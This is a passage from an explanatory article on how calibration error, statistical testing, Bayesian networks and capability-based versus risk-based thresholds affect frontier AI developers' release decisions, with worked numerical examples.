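Suppose that t is 5% and the estimates could be off by up to 7 percentage points. The new threshold is 3%. A model with an estimate of 3% has a true risk between 0% and 10%. Holding it back wastes at most 5, and releasing it loses at most 10 − 5 = 5. Below 3%, mistakenly holding the model back would be the worse error. The threshold moves down because a risk cannot be less than zero, so an estimate of 3% can be at most 3 points too high but up to 7 points too low.

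With this adjustment, C's 4% estimates for the riskier models are above the threshold, and the total cost drops from 1,900 to 1,400. But A's 4% estimates are for the *safer* models, so the same adjustment would lead the developer to hold back all 1,000 models, at a cost of 5,000. A developer that knows which way its estimates err should correct them instead.

Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a version of the rule based on the average error. Adjusting the threshold helped when they trained the prediction model on few patients, but with more training data, allowing for a large error did more harm than good. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and using it was harmful for them at some thresholds. Adjusting the threshold almost eliminated that harm.

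At the low thresholds that suit catastrophic risks, even small possible errors make the rule require precautions for every model. With a 1% threshold, this happens if any estimate could be off by 2 percentage points. In the version based on average error, just over 1 point is enough. This gives some support to a rule-out standard like the one Anthropic used in 2025, but it also means that the estimate no longer affects the decision.

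### Guarantees that a developer can check

The expected calibration error limits how much a decision-maker can lose by taking forecasts at face value, but nobody can reliably estimate it from data when forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1. Rossellini and colleagues propose using the cutoff calibration error instead. For each interval of forecasts, such as 3% to 6%, they add up outcome minus forecast for the cases in the interval and divide the total by the number of *all* cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value that any interval gives.

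They prove that acting at the right threshold then loses at most twice the cutoff error, compared with the best rule that never treats a higher forecast as safer than a lower one. C's cutoff error is 0.006, so its loss from misreading is at most 1.2 per model, or 1,200 in all. The actual loss is 500, and the expected calibration error gave a tighter limit of 600.

The cutoff error has the advantage that a developer can estimate it, given enough cases. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 22.4/√n of the true value, where n is the number of cases. Below about 500 cases, this margin is larger than 1, the largest possible error, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 5 million cases. The real margin is probably smaller than the proven one, but no developer releases enough frontier models to provide even hundreds of cases.

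Smooth calibration error is easier to keep low and guarantees less. It is close to zero for a forecaster who says 50.01% before every dry day and 49.99% before every wet one, because tiny changes would make those forecasts calibrated. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to such forecasts can stop them from systematically misleading the people who use them. Enough noise makes the two forecasts almost indistinguishable, so someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% is right about half the time instead of never. If the original forecasts were within ε of being calibrated, the noisy ones have an expected calibration error of the order of √ε, and no method of this kind can do better in general. But the noise adds no information, and a developer would struggle to defend a release decision that depended on a random number.

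Another approach is to test the threshold directly, without relying on the stated probabilities being accurate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested this on AI models that make quick decisions, such as whether to block a message. It set a limit on the share of allowed messages that could be harmful. Taking the stated probabilities at face value broke the limit in 42% of the settings that could be checked. Choosing the threshold that had looked best on past cases broke it in 52%. A method called Learn Then Test, which approves a threshold only if past cases give strong statistical evidence that it meets the limit, broke it in 7.8%. But this method often approved no threshold at all. With a 5% limit, it approved one in only 10 of 47 settings.

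A limit on the average risk is also looser than a threshold for each case. In the thousand-model example, 100 of the models have a risk of 10%, but releasing every model would still meet a 5% limit because the average risk is 1.9%.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

These methods all assume that someone has already decided which losses matter and how much. In medicine, researchers can at least put numbers on the losses. Rothblum and Yona quote one set of values for colorectal cancer that assigns a loss of 100 to missing a cancer, 11 to treating one and 1 to an unnecessary procedure. Catching a cancer then reduces the loss by 89, so doctors should act when the risk of cancer is above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

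Other industries use limits on harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

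The case for risk thresholds in AI is that a capability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well others can defend themselves. Unless a developer links capabilities to harm, it has trouble justifying any particular level of safeguards. A risk threshold can also be calculated directly from the cost ratio, but no formula converts that ratio into a score on a virology test.

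A practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it. Experts' estimates of outbreak risk differed 200-fold, and no track record can show which of them is right. A company that wants to release its model can always find a respectable expert whose estimate is low, but it will find it harder to dispute a test that the model has passed.

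That advantage disappears if the threshold is vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that developers' thresholds for hacking often used words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and did not specify whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. A few were more precise. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's covered flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped it.

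A developer can use a risk threshold to decide where to set a capability threshold. Ziosi and colleagues list Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung among the researchers who offer guidance on this. For example, the forecasts made after Active Site's laboratory trial put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI's help, and at 1.3% if 50% did. If the risk rises in a straight line between those points, a 1% risk threshold corresponds to a success rate of 37.5%.

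The capability threshold now includes the forecasters' errors. If the forecasts are five times too low, a model just below the 37.5% threshold carries a risk of almost 5%. The developer would have to change the threshold whenever the forecasts changed, as cardiologists did when they revised their risk equations and treatment threshold together. It would also have to separate the effect of its own model from everything else that would be different in a world where half of novices succeed.

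### A network of causes

Jackson and colleagues suggest calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a probability for each of its possible values. Arrows show which quantities affect which others. When new evidence changes one node, the network recalculates the rest.

Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They sketch the network without filling in real probabilities, but a study they cite has enough data for a very small version of it. Among people who received phishing emails from an automated AI system, 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% for traditional emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter that good protected everyone, the click rate for the AI-written emails would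 be 54% × 2.75%, or about 1.5%. If it protected half of them, the rate would be about 28%. The filter would have to protect around 80% of people to bring the rate back down to 12%.

The attackers' capability is the same in all three cases, so a capability threshold would lead to the same decision in each. The result depends mostly on how many people have a good filter, so that is the next thing to measure. These models are now old, and real attackers would adapt their emails to get past the filter.

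Experts can fill gaps in the data. One method treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of past cases. If an expert's estimate of 2% counts as 100 cases, and 3 of 50 attempted attacks then succeed, the new estimate is (2 + 3)/150, or 3.3%. The choice of 100 is also a judgment, and with a larger number, new results would change the estimate less.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert a model's test results into probabilities, and no record of intolerable outcomes to check the network against. They also note that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. Cyber risk is probably the easiest place to start, because attacks are common and companies already collect data on them. A network for engineered epidemics would consist largely of expert opinion, so its final estimate would be no more trustworthy than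 the experts' own estimates.

Jackson and colleagues also object that current thresholds are strict cut-offs that treat a model as either risky or safe. A network gives a probability instead, which is more informative, but the developer still needs a cut-off to decide whether to release the model.

### Few releases, rare harm and disputed losses

Even a thousand releases would be too few to test A's estimates properly. Their net benefit of 0.0053 depends on 10 harmful models, and that number could easily have been 5 or 18 by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.013, so the developer could barely tell that using A's estimates was better than releasing everything.

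Learn Then Test has a similar problem. Messoudi and Mansar point out that it needs a minimum number of cases even if none of them goes wrong. Certifying with 90% confidence that at most 5% of releases are harmful takes 45 releases, all harmless. A 1% limit takes 230. A developer with five major releases a year would need 9 years to certify the 5% limit and 46 years to certify the 1% limit. The models would also have to be equally dangerous on average, which is very unlikely when each is more capable than the last. Combining the record with expert opinion does not solve this. If an expert's estimate of 2% is given the same weight as 100 cases, five harmless releases lower it only to 1.9%.

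The methods are much better suited to decisions that developers make constantly, such as whether to block a request. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests screens huge numbers of requests, and people can label a sample of them as harmful or harmless within days. Developers can use net benefit or Learn Then Test to choose the classifier's threshold, although past cases will become a weaker guide as attackers change their wording. For release decisions, developers can apply the same measures to outcomes that come sooner than a catastrophe, such as whether outside testers break a safeguard within a month. This tests only part of the risk estimate, but that part affects the decision.

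More data would not settle disputes about losses. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis struggles with harms that are hard to quantify, and that little is known about how well the alternatives work for AI. One alternative is to compare options across many possible futures and choose the one that does acceptably in most of them. Jackson and colleagues call defining intolerable risk a question for society, not statistics, especially since most people exposed to the risk have no say in it.

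Developers can still narrow the dispute by publishing the range of thresholds that would lead to the same decision. In the thousand-model example, anyone whose threshold is between 1% and 10% should hold back the same 100 models, so a company that favours 8% and a critic who favours 2% agree on which models to release. If the critic favours 0.5%, they disagree about 900 models, and testing those models more precisely will not resolve the disagreement.
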